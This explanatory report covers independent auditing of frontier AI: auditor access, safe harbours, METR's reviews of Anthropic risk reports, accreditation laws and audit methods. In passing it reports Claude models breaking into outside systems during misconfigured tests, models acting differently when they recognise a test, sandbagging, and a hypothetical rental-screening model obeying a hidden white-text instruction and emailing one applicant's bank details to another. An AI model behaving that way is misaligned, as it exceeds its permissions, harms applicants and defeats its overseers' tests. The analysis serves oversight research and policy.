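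If a chatbot doesn't answer a question about pathogens, the model may lack the information, it may have it but refuse to give it, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. A tester with only black-box access often can't tell which of these happened, and the risks are quite different. A filter on the company's servers gives no protection once someone steals the model, whereas a model that never learned the subject is still safer after a theft.

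White-box access also allows stronger attacks. A tester who can see the model's internals can calculate which small changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, and repeat the calculation until one gets past the safeguards, while a black-box tester has to guess which prompts might work. Casper and colleagues also argue that black-box tests give developers little help in fixing the faults these tests reveal.

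Like penetration testing, black-box testing can prove that a fault exists but is much weaker evidence that none does.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026, using an API to give it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did too well for the results to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on earlier trends and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. Deeper access alone would not have solved the problem, because METR also needed harder tasks.

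### The case for keeping auditors out

The strongest argument for secrecy is that nobody can undo a leak. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its language model LLaMA, and within about two weeks the files were circulating publicly. Anderljung and colleagues warn that even details of a model's size or training methods could help someone else build a similar one.

Developers also have commercial secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of what the company can't publish, and adds that some safety information would be useful to malicious people. An auditor's results may be useful to them too, because a report explaining exactly how a model helped with a biological weapon would help people make one.

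Testing can also do damage directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. They also lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's released models, which is standard for such tests. Auditors need such models for good reasons, but an ordinary mistake with one can harm people outside the audit.

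These arguments justify controlling access but not refusing it. The argument about leaks is strongest against letting auditors take copies of a model away, which most of the nine kinds of access don't require.

### Letting auditors look without taking copies

Under structured access, the auditor uses the model through a controlled interface while the developer keeps the model itself. In NIST's face-recognition tests, for example, NIST feeds photographs into each company's software and scores the results without needing the source code or training data. Access alone was not enough, because NIST compared demographic groups only after outsiders prompted it to.

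If the developer runs the interface, it may be able to see every question the auditor asks, and the auditor has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the public uses. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a third party could run the interface instead, but the third party would then have to protect the model as securely as the developer does.

Anderljung and colleagues would vet prospective auditors on their expertise, their independence and whether they can be trusted not to leak dangerous information. Raji and colleagues would also limit each auditor's access to what the audit's scope requires.

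Where even on-site reading by a few auditors would reveal too much, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse the material and summarise it for the auditors. This protects the secret, but the auditors would then depend on a system that might leave out something important, so they would have to test it first.

### Protection for testers nobody invited

Structured access helps only people whom a developer or regulator has approved. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to protect everyone else who tests in good faith.

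Longpre and colleagues propose two safe harbours for researchers. Under the legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue over good-faith research if the researcher follows the usual rules for reporting weaknesses. The technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. Someone testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime looks much like someone who wants to commit one, so the company may suspend both. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a fair appeal.

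OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the proposal still described the scope as unclear. Nearly two years later, Brundage and colleagues were still asking companies and lawmakers to create safe harbours. They want the protection to cover only testers who follow established best practice, and they want someone to remain liable for any harm.

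A safe harbour also doesn't give testers more access to a model. It would have helped the New York University researchers whom Facebook threatened, but someone testing a frontier model under its protection could still see only what a customer sees. Companies have since given much more access to a few evaluators they invited.

### What evaluators receive now

At the end of 2025, most evaluators still had only black-box access. But Brundage and colleagues found that a few government institutes had tried deeper access, such as reading the company's internal documents or a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Most evaluators worked under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public.

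For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's staff read the unredacted report, received written answers to their questions and interviewed Anthropic employees. Anthropic's report dealt with the danger that a model might work against the company or its users. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review among the first to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels.

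Access in 2026 varied by project. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. In the same period, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But in June, METR tested Mythos 5 with little more than API access.

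On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team the "employee-like" access it had promised in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, though Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

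An evaluator who sits in the company's offices can overhear a problem that isn't recorded in any document. But working beside the company's staff every day could also make evaluators more lenient, as familiarity does in other kinds of audit.

### METR's October 2026 review

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows what an evaluator can learn from an unpublished document. METR published the review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic's announcement, but it had agreed to do the work before the new arrangement and did not have the deeper access.

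Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims in its section on misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. They include that Anthropic's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors models that its own staff use. Automated systems check records of the models' actions, usually afterwards, and other measures, such as sandboxes and code reviews, are meant to block harmful actions.

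*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept their conclusions.

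The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Their agreement is therefore reassuring only about models of roughly that ability, and may not hold for the next ones.

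The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same verdict of low risk while trusting the monitoring too much. Access to the internal version changed the reasons for the verdict, and those reasons will matter more as models become able to do greater damage.

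Even so, the reviewers saw only what Anthropic had chosen to write down. They could judge whether the company's evidence supported its argument, but not whether it had collected all the evidence.

The break-ins during security tests show why an auditor needs access to raw records. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but it did so because an outsider was going to see the raw records. An auditor who had read only a summary of the first search would have had no reason to suspect that it had missed any transcripts.

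Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should form their own hypotheses and look for evidence. To do that, they need raw records and the freedom to search them, as well as the documents a company offers to support its claims.

METR had wider access for its next review, which covered a different section of the August report, about the danger that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and judged that Anthropic had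 understated how much its research was speeding up.

The two reviews addressed different questions, so they can't show how much of the disagreement came from the extra access. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the key evidence for its broader findings on the pace of research was material that Anthropic redacted before publication.

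## Who may audit, and who checks the auditors

An evaluator who reads a developer's confidential records might misunderstand them, leak them or go easy on the company. People who see only the published conclusion can't tell whether this has happened, so they need some assurance about the evaluator as well as the model. Accountants have to pass exams before they can practise, and a professional body can strike them off, but in most places anyone can still set up as an AI auditor.

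### Accreditation or a licence

Auditors can often find work without accreditation, though customers may prefer those who have it. Where the law requires a licence, they cannot work without one. Both accreditation and licensing are much more useful if they can be revoked. The FDA, for example, may withdraw a food auditor's accreditation if the auditor certifies a supplier later linked to an outbreak of illness, or refuses to show the agency its records.

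Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation for three reasons. They expect demand for AI audits to grow, and substantial evidence suggests that licensing reduces the supply of a service. They think government agencies have too little capacity and expertise to inspect AI systems directly any time soon. They add that accreditation leaves room for official oversight, such as the PCAOB's in accounting. Incidents in the medical-device industry likewise led to oversight of the organisations that audit device makers.

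The argument about government capacity is the weakest of these. It is a good reason not to rely on government inspectors, but a government can license private auditors without being able to do their work, since it needs only enough experts to judge the applicants. The argument about the supply of auditors is much stronger, especially for frontier AI, where qualified testers are already scarce and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028.

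A smaller supply of auditors might be worth accepting if licences made them much better, but Raji and colleagues found little sign of such an improvement in other occupations. Several studies of American accountants, including one of a rule requiring 150 hours of university credit, found that tightening or loosening the requirements made no meaningful difference to quality. Stricter licensing of dentists did not improve their patients' average dental health. One study of teachers linked stricter licensing to a wider spread of pupils' test scores, while others found no effect on scores.

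These studies mostly compare stricter licensing with looser licensing, so they don't show what would happen if anyone could practise dentistry. Accountants and dentists also have long-established training, which AI auditors lack. Raji and colleagues say that the literature strongly supports training, standards and accreditation, but the studies they cite are about training, standards and inspection, and none compares accredited auditors with unaccredited ones. The closest evidence is a finding that auditors publicly recognised for their accuracy tend to do more accurate audits, particularly when they have conflicts of interest, but those auditors may have been better to begin with.

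The FRONTIER Act would have the federal government license the organisations that assess the largest developers. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* counts this as one of the two strongest ways to vet frontier models before release, along with vetting by CAISI, the government's own AI centre.

### Training auditors and inspecting their work

Qualified people can still reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food-safety inspectors who looked at identical conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. Two AI auditors deciding whether a developer's safeguards are "adequate" have much less to go on than inspectors with a written code and a kitchen to examine, so they could easily disagree at least as often.

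Training inspectors and having them review one another's work can reduce the disagreement. In a randomised trial, this made food inspections more accurate and more consistent. In a separate study of supply-chain audits, better-trained teams found significantly more violations. The trial is better evidence because companies may send their best-trained teams to the worst factories, which would make training look more useful than it is.

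An AI oversight board could copy the method fairly cheaply by giving two teams the same test results and internal documents, having them write their conclusions separately, and then having them discuss every difference. The board would learn which questions its standards leave unclear, and the auditors would learn where their judgments differ from their peers'. This would not help if all the auditors overlooked the same problem.

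There is also evidence that inspecting auditors improves the quality of audits. One study found that PCAOB inspections did this for company audits by prompting weaker auditors to leave the market. This fits the finding described earlier that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not. Regulators can fine accountants who break the rules on independence or even ban them from the industry. But the PCAOB also encourages firms to cooperate by keeping defects in their quality controls out of its published reports if the firms fix them within 12 months.

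Expelling weak auditors is riskier when there are few to replace them. Accounting has enough firms that clients of a failed auditor can find another. If a board overseeing AI auditors expelled one of the few organisations that can test for biological risks, developers might have nobody left to hire for that work. At first, the board would probably do more good by retraining poor auditors than by removing them, except when they had been dishonest.

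### Campaign groups or vetted specialists

Raji and colleagues want certification to be open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics. They argue that if only academics get access, audits may focus on questions novel enough to publish and neglect what other communities need to know. Other groups also have methods that academics don't. For example, a tenants' organisation can find people a screening tool has turned down, and a newspaper can persuade them to talk.

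Anderljung and colleagues are more worried about leaks, so the ASPIRE criteria reserve deep access for accredited or vetted outsiders. Raji and colleagues accept vetting too, so they disagree mainly about what auditors should have to show. A board that required a secure office, published research on machine learning and a record of keeping secrets would approve METR and turn away the tenants' organisation, even if the audit were about renters.

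Journalists, law firms and campaign groups could qualify as auditors only by giving up some of what makes them effective. An accredited auditor would have to keep most of what it saw confidential, as an accountant does, while a journalist who discovers something alarming will want to publish it. A newspaper could accept secrecy for a single audit, but it would then know things about the company that it couldn't report. Law firms and campaign groups might want to use what they saw in a lawsuit. Raji and colleagues include the use of audit data for other purposes among the violations for which auditors could lose their credentials.

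In a field scan first presented in 2022, *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Joy Buolamwini catalogued people and organisations in auditing, anonymously surveyed 152 of those people and interviewed ten leading figures. They recommended compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, and direct involvement of the people most likely to be harmed. They were more tentative about credentials, recommending formal evaluation of auditors and only "potentially" accreditation. The people they surveyed work in or near auditing, so they would gain from a law requiring audits but have less obvious reason to want their own work evaluated.

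The two sides are easier to reconcile if credentials depend on the access an audit needs. Anyone could test a public chatbot under a safe harbour. An auditor who wanted a version without safeguards would need accreditation, and one who tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons might also need a security clearance. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar accreditation programme, with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialties. They also suggest subcontracting and consortia for audits that no single organisation has the expertise to do. A tenants' organisation could then help set the questions and interpret the results while a specialist laboratory tested the model.

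The research on dentists and teachers has little bearing on the highest tier, where a permit would mainly be meant to keep dangerous information from spreading. A background check can help do that even if it doesn't improve auditors' skills.

However, auditors drawn from a short list of approved specialists may become complacent. In a field this small, they will often know one another, review one another's work and hope for jobs at the companies they audit. Admitting some outsiders would make complacency less likely, even if the outsiders never saw the most sensitive material.

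### What people have built since 2022

The schemes below are at very different stages. Evaluators wrote one of them for themselves, three are state laws and two are still proposals.

| Scheme | Status | Who sets the standard | Who can remove an auditor | What stays voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Published | A group of evaluation organisations | Nobody can bar one from working | Following it |
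| "Auditor of auditors" | Proposal | A non-profit, with final government approval | The non-profit | Not settled |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with a registry due by 1 January 2029 | Auditors follow recognised industry standards, and the state may add rules | A state agency, with a separate process for accountants | Having an audit, unless another law requires one |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The same agency, after consulting working groups | The agency, by ending its designation | Seeking designation and hiring a designated auditor |
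| Virginia HB 797 | Law ordering a study | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | Everything |
| Hassabis plan | Proposal | A new US-led standards body | Not settled | Not settled |

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations, is the only one of the six that evaluators can already use. They can cite it when a developer offers unreasonable terms. But the Forum is a private group and cannot stop anyone who ignores the conditions from selling evaluations. Evaluators are also setting their own rules, much as American accountants did before Enron.

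Governments have also started to advise evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is meant to support third-party evaluators and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU. It is the network's first such guidance, according to UK AISI (2026). Like AEF-1, it is advice, so nobody can lose the right to audit by ignoring it.

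Brundage and colleagues want a supervisor with more power. Their "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB that could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. A government would have the final say over its standards to give them legitimacy, but the body is also meant to innovate as fast as the private sector. These aims conflict if officials take a year to approve each change. As a compromise, the government could approve the broad rules, such as those on conflicts of interest, and leave test methods to the non-profit.

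They also recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of how good audits and auditors are. That could begin without a new law. Governments could also require audits of the AI systems they buy, with stricter requirements in fields such as health and defence, so the proposal doesn't depend on making every developer hire an accredited auditor.

### California's registry and its seal of approval

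California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Together they separate permission to work from proof of competence, both of which a licence normally provides.

Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 must first register with California's Government Operations Agency. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A journalist who tests a public chatbot is probably outside this definition, so some uninvited testing could continue without registration. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the requirement as covering any AI audit, which is too broad.

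Auditors must register, but the law does not require them to pass an exam. To register, an auditor submits its contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its standard operating procedure, from which it may redact trade secrets. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors must assign people who together have the necessary skills, but nobody checks this in advance.

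The conduct rules are stricter. Auditors may not audit their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Nobody working on an audit may seek or negotiate a job with that company until the audit ends. These rules address much of what Bak-Coleman found missing from AEF-1, but not evaluators' fear of losing future access.

California's final rules are also weaker than earlier drafts, which barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law has no such waiting period. Brundage and colleagues want one for moves in both directions, but California requires it only for people moving from the company to the auditor.

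Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency may investigate complaints, and a violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the state's attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Unlike the PCAOB, the agency doesn't have to inspect auditors' work routinely. It will depend heavily on whistleblowers, because usually only someone with inside knowledge of an audit can tell that it was poor.

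Licensed accountants, unlike other auditors, can meet the law's standards of independence and competence by following their profession's existing rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. Accountants have long experience with evidence and conflicts of interest, but the board's expertise is in accountancy, so it may struggle to judge whether an accounting firm tested a language model properly.

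Registration could also be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered all of that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a small non-profit could not. The final law limits fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, which may be lower than the estimate.

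SB 813 addresses competence by creating a title, "independent verification organisation", for auditors who have shown that they can assess AI risks (the final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, the same agency must set criteria for the title and procedures for suspending or withdrawing it. The procedures must account for factors including conflicts of interest, cybersecurity lapses and false statements in applications or audit reports. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

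Organisations with the title must report every year on their methods and on any changes in their governance or funding that affect their independence. But auditors can work without the title, and developers don't have to hire an organisation that holds it. In practice the title is close to what Raji and colleagues mean by accreditation, except that a government agency awards it.

The main incentive to use these organisations disappeared as the bill changed. In an early version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model. A person harmed by the model would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which companies volunteer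 for verification to gain a trusted signal and "legal clarity". California now offers much less of that clarity. The change helps people who sue and reduces the danger of audit-washing, but it gives developers less reason to volunteer.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws are a first step towards more audits being required or expected. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) to expect 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If they are right, California will have a list of auditors and a way to identify the better ones before it requires many audits. New York City's hiring law required audits before the city had either.

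### Virginia's study and the Hassabis plan

In Virginia, HB 797 as introduced would have let organisations apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence to verify AI systems, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). A companion bill in the state Senate would have added an advisory board to help license and audit the verifiers. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, urged lawmakers to reject HB 797, arguing that it would create a mandatory regime without clear evidence that it would improve safety.

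The version that became law in April 2026 only ordered a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gave a legislative commission until 1 November to report on whether the state should develop a framework for verifiers. The commission had to consider whether anyone can measure the risks and what a framework would cost. It had to examine licensing only if it recommended a framework. This sequence is sensible, because a state can't test verifiers' competence until it knows what they should be able to measure.

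On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious national plan, a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body (discussed in Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, *How to Design a Better AI Regulator*, 2026). He compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is independent of the government and funded by the industry, but gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

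Within a week, the Trump administration was considering a similar idea. ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, though the president had not yet reviewed the proposal. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release.

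A body that tests models is an auditor, so someone would have to supervise it. FINRA answers to the SEC, and the administration's proposal would give the AI regulator the same supervisor. The SEC knows a great deal about conflicts of interest in finance, but it would need new staff to judge whether a test for cyberattack skills was any good.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that the Hassabis plan doesn't settle who would finance the body, or whether developers would have to give it access. It also warns that industry funding could create conflicts of interest. This worry is greater than it is for FINRA in finance, because FINRA oversees a large industry, while a few AI developers, including the one Hassabis runs, could supply most of this body's budget and expertise.

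Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an earlier article in the same newspaper that called organisations like FINRA opaque and unaccountable private bodies with powers that belong in government, but responds that frontier AI changes too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. However, an article in Lawfare argues that without truly independent agencies, a government supervisor's attitude will follow the party in power, wherever in government the supervisor sits. The PCAOB's recent budget cuts and change of leadership suggest that this could also happen to a body outside the government if officials appoint its board.

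Developers are choosing auditors before the rules on who may audit are settled. The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire theirs by the end of 2026, a year before California has to publish its criteria and two years before its registry has to open. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from a requirement to use it, but without those definitions, two of the six companies could keep the same promise by hiring auditors of very different quality.

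## Fixed tests or open search

Two competent auditors can examine the same model and report different findings if one answers a set question and the other searches for problems more broadly. Raji and colleagues want audits to have a precise scope, because an auditor with a vague mandate tends to produce findings that are hard to understand and act on. They would start from existing law, so they take their example of a good question from the Fair Housing Act. Anderljung and colleagues want a freer search, because fixed tests go out of date, can be cheated, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests, and may miss unknown dangers.

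The two papers differ partly because they address different systems. The 2022 proposal is mostly about fields such as hiring and housing, where laws already define many of the harms, while the ASPIRE paper is about models whose abilities nobody fully knew. Neither group rejects the other approach entirely. Raji and colleagues want many different outsiders to bring their own precise questions, and Anderljung and colleagues accept that many benchmarks are highly informative. But an auditor with limited time still has to decide how to divide it between fixed tests and open search.

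### One model, two audits

Suppose landlords use a general-purpose language model to read rental applications and recommend which tenants to accept. The model can open attachments and send emails.

One auditor tests whether the model treats applicants differently because of their race, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. The auditor writes 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, which suggests a white person in one and a Black person in the other. In 900 pairs, the model gives both applicants the same answer. In 70 it recommends only the applicant with the white-sounding name, and in 30 only the applicant with the Black-sounding name. If the names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would turn up less than once in 10,000 tests. This is strong evidence of discrimination, and the auditor can repeat the test next year to see whether the developer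 has fixed the problem.

Another auditor has no set question and spends two weeks trying to make the model misbehave. This auditor finds that the model will approve an application if the applicant's payslip contains a hidden line of white text with an instruction to approve it. With some effort, the auditor also gets the model to email one applicant's bank details to another. The discrimination test would have missed both faults, because none of its 2,000 applications contained a hidden instruction or a request for someone else's data.

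But the open search would probably miss the discrimination, because the model recommends the two groups at rates only four percentage points apart and no single recommendation looks wrong. The search also can't show how often the faults occur in ordinary use, or whether a rival's model is better, since another team would have tried different tricks.

The two methods work well in sequence. Once someone discovers the white-text trick, the auditor can turn it into a fixed test with hundreds of variations and run it on every later version of the model. The people searching can then look for something new.

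### What accountants learned about rules

Accountants have tried both detailed rules and professional judgement. Raji and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Joseph Carcello, Ann Vanstraelen and Michael Willenborg of Belgian going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may not survive. When Belgian standards moved towards rule-based procedures, auditors made fewer errors and became more independent. One plausible reason for their independence is that they could tell an angry client they had to follow the rules. Without common standards, a company can also shop around for an auditor whose judgement suits it.

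However, Raji and colleagues warn that overly detailed standards can encourage a "compliance mentality", citing a 2019 paper by Pingyang Gao and Gaoqing Zhang. Auditors who mostly follow checklists have less reason to develop their skills, and they cope worse with unusual cases.

The Belgian result may not carry over fully to AI. A company that an auditor has worried about either fails or survives, so people can eventually count the auditors' mistakes and improve the rules. Nobody gets such a clear answer about whether a model's safeguards were adequate, at least until they fail. Much of the work on a new frontier model also involves unusual cases, where box-ticking does worst. The accounting evidence therefore supports detailed rules for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether the developer ran the tests it reported, but gives much less support to rules on how auditors should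 search for new dangers.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models now often recognise when someone is testing them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

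*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a different result. In a task that tempted models to cheat, adding one line saying that the task was a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

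A test can make a model look better or worse than it is in ordinary use. Open search has the same problem, because an elaborate trap can look just as artificial as a benchmark. Auditors can compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has started to do, but only if the developer lets them see those records.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how long the auditor works, what it sees and how much it must trust the company. The example conclusions in the table paraphrase theirs. The costs are rough estimates, and the last row gives Brundage and colleagues' forecasts from January 2026.

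| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | An API to several versions of the model, and some internal information about it | Deeper access to important systems, internal records and staff in several departments | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Level 3 access, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice |
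| Example conclusion | We found no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | We reproduced the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure this time | The company has carried out no secret training runs above an agreed size | The company has kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
| What the auditor can miss | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | Problems in areas it didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |
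| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Feasible | Already | By mid-2026, with investment | Perhaps early 2027, with investment | Perhaps late 2027, with investment |

A company might claim that its chatbot won't help anyone grow a dangerous pathogen. At level 1, the auditor runs its own private tests and a limited amount of red-teaming, then reports the results. At level 2, it also repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the model it examined is the one the public uses, and looks for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. At level 3, it watches training runs and releases as they happen, which makes it hard for the company to hide a more dangerous model. At level 4, the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat, so several independent teams check the company's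 records, inspect its buildings without warning and take sample chips apart to look for tampering.

The audit levels combine fixed tests with open search, and higher levels have a larger share of open search. A level 1 auditor mostly has time for prepared tests, while a level 3 auditor can follow up any suspicion.

Level 1 is a modest standard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't count such work as an audit. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay the auditor, so an auditor paid by the developer, which the Illinois law allows, could not reach that level however good its access was. Price may also hold companies back, since a level 2 audit could cost about $1 million, the largest fine in Illinois for a first violation.

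The METR team that began working inside Anthropic in October 2026 may be the best candidate for level 2, since it has an office and internal tools. Whether it reaches that level will depend on how it uses them, including whether it reproduces the company's own tests and examines how the company makes decisions.

### Auditing the whole company

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, because the auditor treats one part of the company as if it represented the whole. They describe four kinds, two of which best show why testing a single model isn't enough.

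"Portfolio blindness" occurs when an auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system. Developers have many models at once, including unfinished versions, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the company's engineers use a version that doesn't refuse.

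"Boundary mismatch" is a security problem. A company may protect its public interface well but leave the computers that store its models exposed, so a thief could bypass the filters the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen.

To avoid these errors, they want the lead auditor to combine evidence about the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can point to an undisclosed model, which tests of a known model can't do. If a company's chips ran at full capacity all year but its records account for only 80% of the work, the auditor would know to ask whether the gap reflects sloppy bookkeeping or a large model that the company hasn't disclosed.

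Auditing a whole company is much broader than answering the precise questions that Raji and colleagues recommend, but the two approaches can work together. Individual auditors can still answer narrow questions, such as whether a company followed its release procedure, as long as someone checks for parts of the company that no auditor has examined. There is no agreed way to combine the answers into one judgement. Brundage and colleagues call for research on an "organizational safety and security case", a structured, evidence-backed argument about the company as a whole.

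An audit with a narrow legal scope, such as the one the Illinois law requires, may not assess whether a developer's approach is adequate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that the yearly audit covers compliance with one section of the law, which among other things requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. An auditor can check fairly easily whether a developer has published this. But a developer could probably comply by describing a weak approach, and the auditor wouldn't have to say that it was weak.

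### One week or six months

The time available largely determines which kind of audit is possible. The ASPIRE paper recommends at least six months of outside scrutiny before release, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got one week in 2025. It also describes what evaluators can do in different lengths of time.

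Evaluators with one to three weeks of access can often find only obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks and try basic prompts and attacks, but they usually can't design new tests, build special software for the model, or repeat a test that went wrong. With longer access, they can do all of this and run each test enough times to trust the result. A developer that gives evaluators a week therefore mostly limits them to fixed tests, even if the contract allows open search.

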